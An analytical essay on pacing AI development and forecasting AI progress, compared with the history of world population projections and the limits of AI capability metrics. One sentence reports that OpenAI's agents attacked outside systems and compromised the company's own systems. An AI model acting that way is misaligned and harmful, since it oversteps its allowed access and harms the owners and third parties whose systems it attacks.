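The US government has more power than any single laboratory to slow AI development across the industry, but in 2026 it mostly declined to use that power. A June executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, but explicitly created no licensing requirement. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump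 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. These powers affect when the public gets a model, but not necessarily how quickly a company trains the next one.

In late September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord, which Basu describes as formalised self-regulation, with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it refers vaguely to future laws.

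Both leading laboratories have asked for more than this. OpenAI wants Congress to pass safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five elements for a federal law, including independent testing and a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the plan but objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and encourages others to race too.

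OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the most specific proposal for a shared limit. In September, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In November, he suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of sufficient progress was a successor to the current tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

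Pachocki expects major new capabilities when OpenAI's loss on its own test data falls to between 0.70 and 0.68. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that this loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year. At the old pace OpenAI would have taken eleven months to cross that range, but at the new pace it would take about seven weeks. Developers would therefore need to agree on the limit and the milestone well before a model came close, because negotiations could easily take longer than seven weeks.

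Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but argued that a complete system would need to make up for the weaknesses of loss, such as its covering only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises two of Anthropic's worries: a limit on loss would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and would leave them time to find better training methods. Research effort could move from a limited stage of training to an unlimited one, just as OpenAI's compute moved from one model to others in August. Kaplan's main aim is to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. Anthropic has begun to publish measures that track this more directly than loss does, including how much of its research AI performs and how well people can oversee its agents.

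*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of compute that a company spends on making models more capable. Each company would log all its computing work and sort it by purpose, with help from AI. It would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 percent of compute, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent.

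Classification is the hard part, because a company could label capability research as something else or move it to computers outside the scheme. Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat their basic version, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. The plan has a commercial advantage over a plain pause because a company can earn money with the chips it takes away from research.

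### How much delay these measures would buy

If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, cutting the amount available for training or research by a factor k sets it back by

T = ln(k) / ln(4)

years. The table applies this formula to the last two measures and gives the length of the others directly. It assumes that each measure applies fully and that no work moves elsewhere.

| Measure | Delay |
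|---|---|
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| Government access before release | up to 30 days, for public release only |
| 20 percent monitoring cost on all training | 7 weeks |
| Research on capabilities cut from 66 to 20 percent of compute | 10 months |

Applying any of these measures once slows the growth of compute only temporarily, just as rising spending speeds it up only temporarily. Growth slows while a share or a cost moves to its new level, then returns to its earlier rate from a lower starting point. To reduce the growth of research compute from fourfold to twofold a year, a company would have to halve research's share every year, from 66 percent to 33, then to about 17 and about 8. The cut could delay capability by more than ten months, though, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and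 would find better methods more slowly.

A delay can still be valuable even if the capability trend soon looks the same as before. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote on X that pacing means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. By that standard, a delay's value depends on how much safety work a company finishes during it.

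### Whether slowing down pays

A family that has two children instead of five usually has more money and time for each child right away, even if its neighbours keep having five. Schooling, city life and better child survival strengthened this advantage decade after decade, so families stayed small without any agreement to limit births.

A laboratory that slows down alone can lose customers, staff and influence to a rival that doesn't. It may want everyone to slow down and still think that slowing alone is the worst choice. Pachocki gives this reason for OpenAI's work on automated AI research, calling the work "the only way to remain at the frontier", but in the same essay doubts that greatly speeding up the field is the right collective decision. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult.

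Some incentives favour caution. OpenAI paused after incidents in which its agents had attacked outside systems or compromised the company's own, which made continuing risky for OpenAI itself. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without the August pause. Amodei says that job candidates have often chosen Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rivals then became more interested in that practice. These benefits to the companies can justify a pause of a couple of weeks, but a much longer one would give competitors more time to catch up or move ahead.

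A population policy has to reach hundreds of millions of couples, whereas an agreement among perhaps half a dozen companies could cover most of the leading AI models. It could also slow progress much more suddenly than births ever fell. But such an agreement would be easier to undo. A company can restart a training run the day a pause ends, whereas women keep the education they have received even if a policy changes. The agreement also would not bind companies that had not joined, including those in other countries.

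### No measured slowdown so far

No published AI trend has yet slowed because people chose to slow it. Time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, after both of OpenAI's pauses, and the only change of pace in Epoch AI's capability index is the speed-up of 2024. OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times as fast in 2026, the year it paused, as in earlier years.

The slow stretch before 2026 probably came from problems with pretraining rather than from caution. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* supports this by quoting Altman, who told TIME that the company had made missteps and fallen behind "specifically on pretraining". A forecaster who saw only the loss curve up to 2025 could have mistaken those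 problems for a ceiling or deliberate restraint.

The pauses were also too short to detect in capability data. At the November pace, stopping all progress for the combined 25 days would leave time horizons about 15 percent shorter than they would otherwise be, while METR's confidence interval for a single model can span a factor of four. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI even reached a record in August, the month the company restricted Astra.

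A deliberate slowdown would probably appear first in how companies use their compute. Anthropic expects its published figures to shift if laboratories coordinate. If the share of compute used for capabilities research fell from report to report, and total compute did not grow faster to make up for it, that would be the first evidence of a lasting change.

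## Forecasting by components: what worked for world population

A fall in births shows up in birth records decades before it much affects a country's total population. Demographers therefore usually forecast births, deaths and migration separately and add up the results, rather than fitting a curve to the total. The United Nations has used this method for most of its world projections, which have been far more accurate than the famous forecasts that failed.

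### Ageing a population step by step

Cohort-component projection starts with a count of the people in each age group. The forecaster multiplies each group by its survival rate, moves the survivors up to the next group, adds the children born in the meantime and adjusts for migration. The forecaster then repeats these steps to project further ahead.

An imaginary country has 1,000 people, no migration and three age groups, each 25 years wide. In every 25-year step, 90 percent of the youngest group survive into the middle group, and 80 percent of the middle group survive into the oldest. To keep the example short, we assume nobody lives past 75. By the end of each step, the youngest group gains an average of 0.64 children for each person who started the step under 25, and 0.40 for each person who started it aged 25 to 49.

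| Age | Year 0 | Year 25 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 500 | 0.64 × 500 + 0.40 × 300 = 440 | 0.64 × 440 + 0.40 × 450 = 462 |
| 25–49 | 300 | 0.90 × 500 = 450 | 0.90 × 440 = 396 |
| 50–74 | 200 | 0.80 × 300 = 240 | 0.80 × 450 = 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,130 | 1,218 |

Fertility in this country is at replacement level from the start, because a young person adds an average of 0.64 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 1 child over a lifetime. The population still grows by 22 percent in 50 years because of population momentum, and eventually settles at about 1,194. Half the people were under 25 in year 0, so the middle group grows from 300 to 450 as they age, and the oldest group grows after that.

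Suppose instead that births run 20 percent below these rates. The population still grows to 1,042 in year 25, then falls back to 1,001 by year 50. A forecaster who had assumed replacement fertility would overestimate the total by 8 percent after 25 years and by 22 percent after 50. They would overestimate the youngest group even more, by 25 percent and then 42 percent.

Real projections use the same arithmetic with more detail. The UN now works with single years of age for each sex and country. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* attributes 79 percent of the growth expected by 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to momentum.

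### The record for the year 2000

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion in 2000. The National Research Council compared this with an estimate of 6.06 billion and found an error of 3.6 percent. UN projections made from 1958 onwards missed the 2000 total by an average of 2.8 percent. Bulatao's *Visible and Invisible Sources of Error in World Population Projections* gives the more often quoted figure of 2.6 percent, based on a slightly different set of 11 world forecasts made since 1957.

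The worst of the UN projections, from 1968, was 7 percent too high when compared with an earlier estimate of the population in 2000. The UN now estimates that nearly 6.2 billion people were alive that year, which makes the 1968 projection about 5 percent too high and the 1958 one about 2 percent too high.

Forecasts for single countries did much worse. The National Research Council found an average error of 4.8 percent in projections five years ahead and 17 percent in those 30 years ahead, and for a few countries the error exceeded 50 percent. Errors were largest for small countries, averaging 19 percent at 20 years for those with fewer than a million people, compared with 4 percent for those with more than 100 million.

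Errors were also largest for the youngest and oldest age groups. In 15-year projections for Europe and Northern America, the UN projected 12 percent too many children under five and 12 percent too few people aged 80 or over. Its projections of the working-age population in the major regions were usually within 2 percent. A school planner would have found these projections much less useful than the accuracy of the world total suggests.

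### Errors that cancelled

Bulatao's method separates the causes of an error. If an asterisk marks a projected value, then

ln(P\*/P) = ln(P₀\*/P₀) + t[(b\* − b) − (d\* − d) + (m\* − m)]

where P is the population after t years, P₀ the starting population, and b, d and m the average yearly rates of births, deaths and net migration. Too many projected births push the total up and too many projected deaths push it down, so a forecaster can get both wrong and still be close.

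In the UN's 1958 projection, errors in the birth and death rates largely cancelled. Keilman (1998), in *How Accurate Are the United Nations World Population Projections?*, compared the projected rates with later estimates for 1950 to 1990. On average, the projection overestimated annual births by 5.5 per thousand people and deaths by 7. By the formula above, either error alone would have put the 1990 total off by about a quarter. Together they left an error of roughly 6 percent, before any error in the starting count. Luck therefore explains much of the projection's reputation for accuracy.

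Luck was only part of the reason the errors cancelled. Bulatao found that about 61 percent of country projections erred in the same direction on births and deaths. A country that develops faster than expected tends to have fewer births and fewer deaths than expected, and these two errors partly offset each other. The typical country projection was off by 13 percent when every component's error was counted in full, and by 7 percent after the errors cancelled.

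Many projections also started from the wrong population count. China's 1953 census added 100 million people to the UN's estimate of the country's 1950 population. Nigeria's 1991 census counted 88 million people where demographers had expected 123 million. Between 1951 and 1996, the UN changed its published estimate of the 1950 world population seventeen times. Starting counts were about 3 percent off for the average country, which explains most of the error in a five-year projection but only about a tenth of it after 30 years. The starting birth, death and migration rates were often wrong too. Bulatao found that wrong starting counts and rates together made up more than half of all error in projections of up to 25 years.

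### Which components failed, and whether forecasters improved

Keilman examined a dozen UN projections made between 1951 and 1988. Every projection that included death rates overestimated the world's death rate, because mortality fell faster than forecasters assumed. Births were about as hard to forecast as deaths, with an average error of 0.23 percentage points against 0.22. This is surprising, since everyone dies exactly once while the number of children people have varies. The errors were similar because data on deaths in Africa and Asia were poor in the 1950s. In Northern America, where records were good, the average error was 0.30 percentage points for births and only 0.06 for deaths.

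Migration was the least predictable component. The National Research Council found that forecasters got even its direction right in only 60 percent of cases. Wars and oil booms can move people within months. Most countries had too little migration for these errors to matter much, but they ruined some projections for the Middle East.

Keilman concluded that UN projections became clearly more accurate over time. The National Research Council agreed about the 1950s and 1960s but found little improvement after that. The average country error for 2000 fell from 18 percent in a 1972 forecast to 4 percent in a 1994 one, mainly because the later forecast looked only six years ahead. Keilman credits part of the improvement to better starting counts and cites studies of a few industrial countries that found only a weak link between more sophisticated methods and greater accuracy.

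### Why the world totals came out well

Inertia probably helped the forecasts most. In the worked example, 61 percent of the people in year 25 were already alive in year 0, so for that group the forecaster only has to estimate survival. The World Bank calculated in 1998 that half the world's people alive that year would still be alive in 2050.

Birth and death rates also change slowly. The world's total fertility rate fell from about 5 to 2.25 in roughly 60 years, or about 1.3 percent a year. A forecaster who assumed constant fertility for five years would have overestimated it by only about 7 percent, and population by much less.

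The world total was also easier to project than its parts because migration cancels out and overestimates for some countries offset underestimates for others. In projections 5 to 15 years long, the average country error was seven or eight times the world error. The offsetting is weaker than a list of 200 countries suggests, because six countries accounted for about half of the absolute error in a typical forecast. China, India, Nigeria and the United States mattered most.

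The component method alone doesn't explain why the world population forecasts worked. American demographers in the 1930s and 1940s also projected births and deaths separately, but the baby boom made their totals far too low. Separating the components shows forecasters which assumptions matter, but they still have to choose the right ones.

The UN's forecast also covered little proportional growth, since the world's population doubled only once from 1958 to 2000. Training compute has been doubling every 5.2 months, so a five-month forecast of it covers about as much proportional growth as the UN's 42-year forecast did.

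### The current projections

The UN's 2024 revision, still the latest on the UN Population Division's website in October 2026, projects that the world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Rival projections show an earlier and lower peak.

| Projection | Peak | Population in 2100 | Total fertility rate around 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations, 2024 | 10.3 billion, mid-2080s | 10.2 billion | 1.8 |
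| Wittgenstein Centre, 2023 | just over 10 billion, around 2080 | 9.9 billion | 1.7 |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion, 2064 | 8.8 billion | 1.66 |

The Wittgenstein Centre, a research group in Vienna, divides each population by education as well as age because educated women tend to have fewer children. It also asks panels of experts about long-run fertility. IHME, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, links fertility to forecasts of schooling, access to contraception and other causes. MoneyWeek's *How the dearth of babies will affect the global economy* reported that IHME's forecast peak in world population, in 2064, was far earlier than expected. In 2024 IHME lowered its fertility forecast for 2100 further, to 1.59 children per woman.

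Two economists, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, made a still lower projection in August 2026. Red Star News' *Global fertility may fall below replacement level for the first time in 2026* (2026) reports that in their model the population peaks at 9 billion in 2056. That peak is about 30 years earlier than the UN's but only 13 percent lower. Growth is so slow near a peak that a small change in births can move its date by decades.

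### Whether very low fertility recovers

According to MoneyWeek, IHME's peak comes so early largely because IHME expects fertility to fall faster in sub-Saharan Africa and other less developed countries. The projections also disagree about countries where women already have far fewer than two children. The UN assumes a slight rebound in many of them. In its model, very low fertility drifts back towards a long-run level for each country. Ciganda, Morini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* that demographers first estimated this part of the model from 21 countries where fertility had risen again, 19 of them in Europe.

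Most of those rises did not last. Ciganda and colleagues looked at 55 countries and territories where fertility had fallen below 1.5 children per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2, but in 32 of those it has since dropped back below 1.5. Part of the rise reflected only a change in the timing of births, as in the postwar baby boom, because women had stopped postponing them.

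*The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) avoids this problem by counting the children women have over their whole lives. Where that number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. The best guess in *Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) is a small rebound from the timing of births, and little more unless society changes a great deal.

The UN's assumption has some basis. In tests by Ciganda and colleagues, fertility that started below 1.5 children per woman rose on average over the next 15 years. Their forecasting method, a small neural network trained on the fertility histories of 230 countries and territories, also predicts modest recoveries at the lowest levels. They disagree with the UN about the level at which recovery gives way to decline, which was about 1.5 in the historical record but 1.66 in the UN's model. The network predicts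 fertility below 1.5 in 58 of 130 countries and territories by 2038, compared with 42 in the UN's forecast.

The network has made serious mistakes too. From 2006 it predicted rising fertility in Hong Kong, Macao, Taiwan and South Korea, but fertility fell in all four, and the UN's model made the same mistake. Starting levels account for part of the dispute between IHME and the UN, as they did for part of the older errors. IHME's average fertility for 2038 is 0.15 below the UN's, but a third of that gap already existed in 2024.

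Fertility matters more as the horizon lengthens and demographic inertia runs out. A lasting rate of 1.8 children per woman makes each generation about 14 percent smaller than the last, and a rate of 1.5 makes it about 29 percent smaller. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes four of the institute's population scenarios. The highest has 1.6 times as many people as the lowest in 2100, and 16 times as many in 2300.

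### How well the stated intervals held

Older UN projections came in high, medium and low variants that differed only in fertility and had no probabilities. The UN now simulates many possible futures for each country, drawing births, deaths and migration at random within limits learned from past data. An 80 percent interval covers the middle 80 percent of those futures. If the intervals are sound, about one outcome in ten should fall below them and one in ten above.

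The published intervals are too recent for a long test, so Ciganda and colleagues ran the UN's fertility model on the data available up to 1995, 2000 and 2006 and checked 15 years of forecasts from each date. Over all countries, the intervals contained close to the stated share of outcomes. But in countries where fertility started between 1.5 and 2.1, nearly 20 percent of outcomes fell below the 80 percent interval, about twice as many as expected. Good average coverage can therefore hide a consistent error in one group. It is also weak evidence that the interval for the world total is reliable, because misses in many countries add up if they all go the same way.

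The UN put the probability that world population will peak this century at about 30 percent in 2013 and 80 percent in 2024. This rise is weak evidence that the first figure was wrong, because a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent can move from 30 percent to 80 percent in up to 30/80, or 37.5 percent, of cases.

### A component model of AI progress

The nearest AI equivalent tracks compute, algorithmic progress and the share of research that AI performs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published one such model in December 2025. It combines compute and algorithms into "effective compute", the amount of training compute that older methods would need for the same result. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the research, which speeds up algorithmic progress and so raises effective compute further. *AI Futures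 Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the process into three stages. AI first automates coding, then learns the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and finally drives an intelligence explosion.

The coding stage ends at a milestone called the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody can observe how much effective compute it takes to reach this milestone, so the original model estimated the amount from METR's time horizons (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

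That choice makes the forecast depend heavily on how time horizons behave beyond the range of the data. Suppose the Automated Coder is ten doublings away, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. The wait is 40 months if every doubling is equally hard, 26 months if each needs 10 percent less progress than the one before, and 64 months if each needs 10 percent more. These figures are illustrative, but the model has a parameter like this, and changing it can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

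METR's research note presents a model with 8 parameters instead of 33. It predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032. Having fewer parameters makes it easier to see what drives the prediction, but doesn't necessarily make the prediction more accurate. The two models also predict dates for different milestones.

In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder in the AI Futures forecasts moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's moved earlier by a similar amount. The mid-year update shortened the timelines slightly further.

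*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a switch to METR's new version of its time horizons as one reason for its revised forecast. That version had shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth without any change in the models. Part of the revision may therefore resemble the one after China's 1953 census, when population projections changed because the starting count did. A better measurement is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it is not evidence that AI sped up during those three months.

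### What has inertia in AI

Installed chips are the closest thing in AI to people already born, because they keep working for years and a forecaster can estimate how many will wear out. Most of the people who will be alive in 25 years have already been born. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and if it keeps tripling every year, the chips running today will supply only a ninth of the compute available in two years.

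Construction and power contracts let forecasters look somewhat further ahead. Data centres under construction show roughly how much capacity could open by late 2028. Power contracts can last much longer. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor due to be restarted at Three Mile Island. These commitments are a less firm basis for a forecast than births, because a company can delay a site or resell its power. They also don't determine how the chips will be used, since a company can switch them from training to serving customers within days.

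New training methods have almost no inertia. Forecasters could not have predicted from the stock of chips in 2023 that reasoning models would arrive the next year, or that the best scores on Epoch AI's capability index would then rise almost twice as fast. Once a method works, rivals can copy it on hardware they already own. In this respect algorithmic progress is more like migration than births, but errors in forecasting it are less likely to offset one another, because the same discovery can raise every company's results at once.

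A forecaster could reasonably give narrow intervals for compute over the next two years and much wider ones for algorithms. Checking the components separately also matters because their errors can cancel in AI, as they did in the 1958 projection. Kaplan's account of Anthropic suggests that this has already happened. Outsiders overestimated Claude's training compute, so anyone who used those estimates to explain its capability would have underestimated how much algorithms contributed. The two errors offset each other while compute and algorithms both grow at their usual rates, but if compute growth slowed, the same forecaster would expect overall progress to slow too much.

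## What the AI curves measure

The biggest limit on comparing AI forecasts with population forecasts is that AI capability has no agreed unit. A census counts people, so demographers can agree on how wrong a forecast was. If a forecaster expected 3 billion people and 4 billion are alive, the forecast was a billion short. AI forecasters plot benchmark scores, time horizons or pretraining loss, and the shape of the curve depends on which they pick.

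### One record, three curves

Suppose the best model's time horizon starts at 1 minute and grows fourfold every year. Suppose also that a model with time horizon h succeeds on tasks of length t with probability

h / (h + t)

This is a simple case of the logistic curve that METR fits to each model's results. The table describes the same imaginary models in three ways.

| Year | Time horizon (minutes) | Doublings since year 0 | Success on 64-minute tasks |
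|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 64 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 256 | 8 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 10 | 94% |
| 6 | 4,096 | 12 | 98.5% |

The time horizon grows exponentially, the number of doublings rises in a straight line, and the success rate follows an exact logistic curve with its inflection point in year 3. That date depends on the choice of 64-minute tasks. With tasks of 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, the inflection point would move to year 5. Someone who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that progress was fastest in year 3.

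A demographer can also plot a population on a logarithmic scale, but still has a good reason to treat the count as basic, because populations can be added. Two towns of 1,000 people have 2,000 people in total. Time horizons can't be added in this way, since two models with one-hour horizons are not equivalent to one model with a two-hour horizon.

The last column also shows benchmark saturation. Between years 5 and 6 the time horizon quadruples as usual, but the success rate gains only about four points because it can't exceed 100 percent. Scores on real benchmarks often level off below 100 percent because some of the official answers are wrong. If 5 percent are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95 percent. Pearl and Reed's ceiling was a guess about the US population, but a benchmark's ceiling has no bearing on what models can eventually do.

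### Why equal steps may not be equal

On an interval scale, equal distances represent equal differences in what is being measured. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same amount of warming as one from 20 to 30. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has this property. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but the scores don't show that they are 50 percent better.

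Game ratings come closest to a scale on which doubling has a clear meaning. The playing strength behind a chess player's Elo rating has a true zero, and doubling it doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. But this works because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning at chess. A model that beats another on 99.9 percent of coding problems is not necessarily a thousand times better at coding.

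Epoch AI's capability index has a subtler problem. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If α is 1, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Those distances come from the chosen formula. Epoch AI also tried a straight line with cut-offs at both ends, and Lewis notes that it fitted the benchmark data equally well, explaining about 87 percent of the variation against 86 percent for the logistic curve.

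The choice of formula makes little difference to the overall pattern. Replacing each model's index score with its rank gives values that correlate at about 0.97 with the original scores. But ranks are a poor measure of speed, because they depend on how often companies release models. A company that splits one large improvement into a hundred small releases moves up a hundred places instead of one.

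Time horizons have the advantage of a real zero and a familiar unit, but they don't settle whether progress is exponential or linear. Lewis finds that a model's time horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6 percentage points of METR's tasks it completes. Progress that looks exponential on a chart of minutes can therefore look linear on a chart of the share of tasks completed.

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the people who attempted the tasks, because the time someone needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. An adult who has memorised the times table can multiply two small numbers much faster than a child who has to work out the answer. The same adult might need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could answer far sooner. Psychologists who study response times have found a similar pattern. METR's own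 engineers were about ten times as fast as outside engineers on tasks from METR's codebase, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of people.

Treating minutes as units of capability also gives strange results. METR's figures are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. By that measure, the 426-minute gain from one version update was larger than the 293 minutes gained between the first computers and Opus 4.5.

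One possible defense of time horizons is that they measure useful work, which employers buy by the hour. Lewis accepts that this helps a little, but thinks time horizons are only loosely linked to productivity. They rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and early 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found effects on their speed ranging from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain. The growth in time horizons is still a real finding about the tasks METR uses. Lewis's argument undermines only the further claim that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

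Rankings alone can still show that this year's best model is better than last year's, and which developer is ahead. Lewis thinks people can often rank large gaps by size as well. For example, most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is, even without a unit for measuring democracy.

### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could bend but never fall, and used the same curve for all the models.

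The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In the flat range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is barely harder for a model, which is why the step from 3 to 30 minutes was so easy. Nguyen and Fithian checked how well each method predicted results on held-out tasks. Their curve did better on all 12 measures, mainly because it improved the estimates for models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods differed little for the strongest models.

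They did not challenge the exponential trend, and one of their results partly supports it. They estimated each model's ability directly from its successes and failures, then rescaled the estimates to compare them with METR's chart. The estimates matched the chart almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), so the chart is a good record of how models' ability on these tasks has grown, even where its minute values are wrong.

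ErnestScribbler's robustness check also found that the trend held up, but the time horizon estimates themselves change more easily. METR (2026) reports in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* that correcting a mistake cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20 percent cut equals about five weeks of progress.

Oddly, a model's time horizon can fall when its results improve. According to Lewis, changing the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it failed lowers its time horizon by about 25 percent. Perfect results on short tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. METR (2026) similarly warns in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that doing better on tasks a model passes only 20 percent of the time can lower its 80 percent time horizon, because a single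 two-parameter curve has to fit both the easier and the harder tasks.

A robust past trend can be consistent with very different futures. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted four reasonable growth models to METR's data. They fitted equally well and agreed about the past, but gave very different forecasts. Nguyen and Fithian add that the straight part of their curve may not continue for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If difficulty rises steeply beyond that length, time horizons will grow more slowly even if ability improves as steadily as before.

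The time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in other kinds of work. METR found that this time barely predicted AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found a weak link between the two across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### Benchmark results and results at work

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, so they leave out much of what researchers do. Its November 2026 tests therefore included work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations, where Kinniment and colleagues found that models had no success. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results.

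A score of zero, like a score of 100 percent, can hide improvement. Models may be getting much better at designing evaluations without yet producing a useful one, and their score would then stay at zero until they suddenly began to succeed. These results show a gap between coding and judgement, but they don't show how fast judgement is improving.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmarks with records of AI use inside OpenAI and Google. The internal figures come from a November OpenAI post and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. For the benchmarks, Naam converted the same models' capability-index scores into METR time horizons. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

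Naam also estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's models reliably handled tasks of only about 12 minutes, and Google's about 9. But 26.7 hours looks too high for an 80 percent horizon. METR's longest result for public models in November was 27 hours at 50 percent success, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons are about a fifth as long. The 80 percent horizon would then be between five and six hours, or roughly 27 times OpenAI's figure.

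At 50 percent success, the gap seems smaller. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. If success falls as tasks get longer, the agents' 50 percent horizon is probably two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Results varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

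The strongest reply to Naam is that some workplace tasks are impossible as given, for example because an agent lacks access to a file it needs. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. Suppose 15 percent of the recorded tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80 percent of all tasks, an agent must then succeed on 94 percent of the rest. If its success on those falls with task length as it does on METR's tasks, the impossible tasks cut its measured 80 percent horizon to about a fifth and its 50 percent horizon to two thirds. If 20 percent of the tasks were impossible, the agent would have to succeed on every other task to reach 80 percent, so it would have no 80 percent horizon.

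This could explain why the gap is so much larger at 80 percent success than at 50 percent, though a fivefold effect is well short of a 33-fold one. It also doesn't make the benchmark a reliable forecast of office work, because real jobs include badly specified tasks, and a good employee notices the problem and asks for help.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's chart would predict. This matters more for the trend than the 33-fold gap does. A constant gap of that size would only delay each milestone, by about 18 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, but a widening gap would mean that AI is improving more slowly at work in the office than on METR's tasks.

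Four months of data cannot settle this, partly because researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold the success rate down even for tasks of the same length. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. The company also announced an automated "research intern" able to do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with Naam's figures, since an agent can do some long tasks without succeeding at 80 percent of them.

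### Loss and capability

Pretraining loss has a precise definition, but it can stay flat while capability rises, as it did, for example, across the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The table also includes OpenAI's models, using figures from Jiqizhixin's *Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curves* (2026). The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within a company.

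| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
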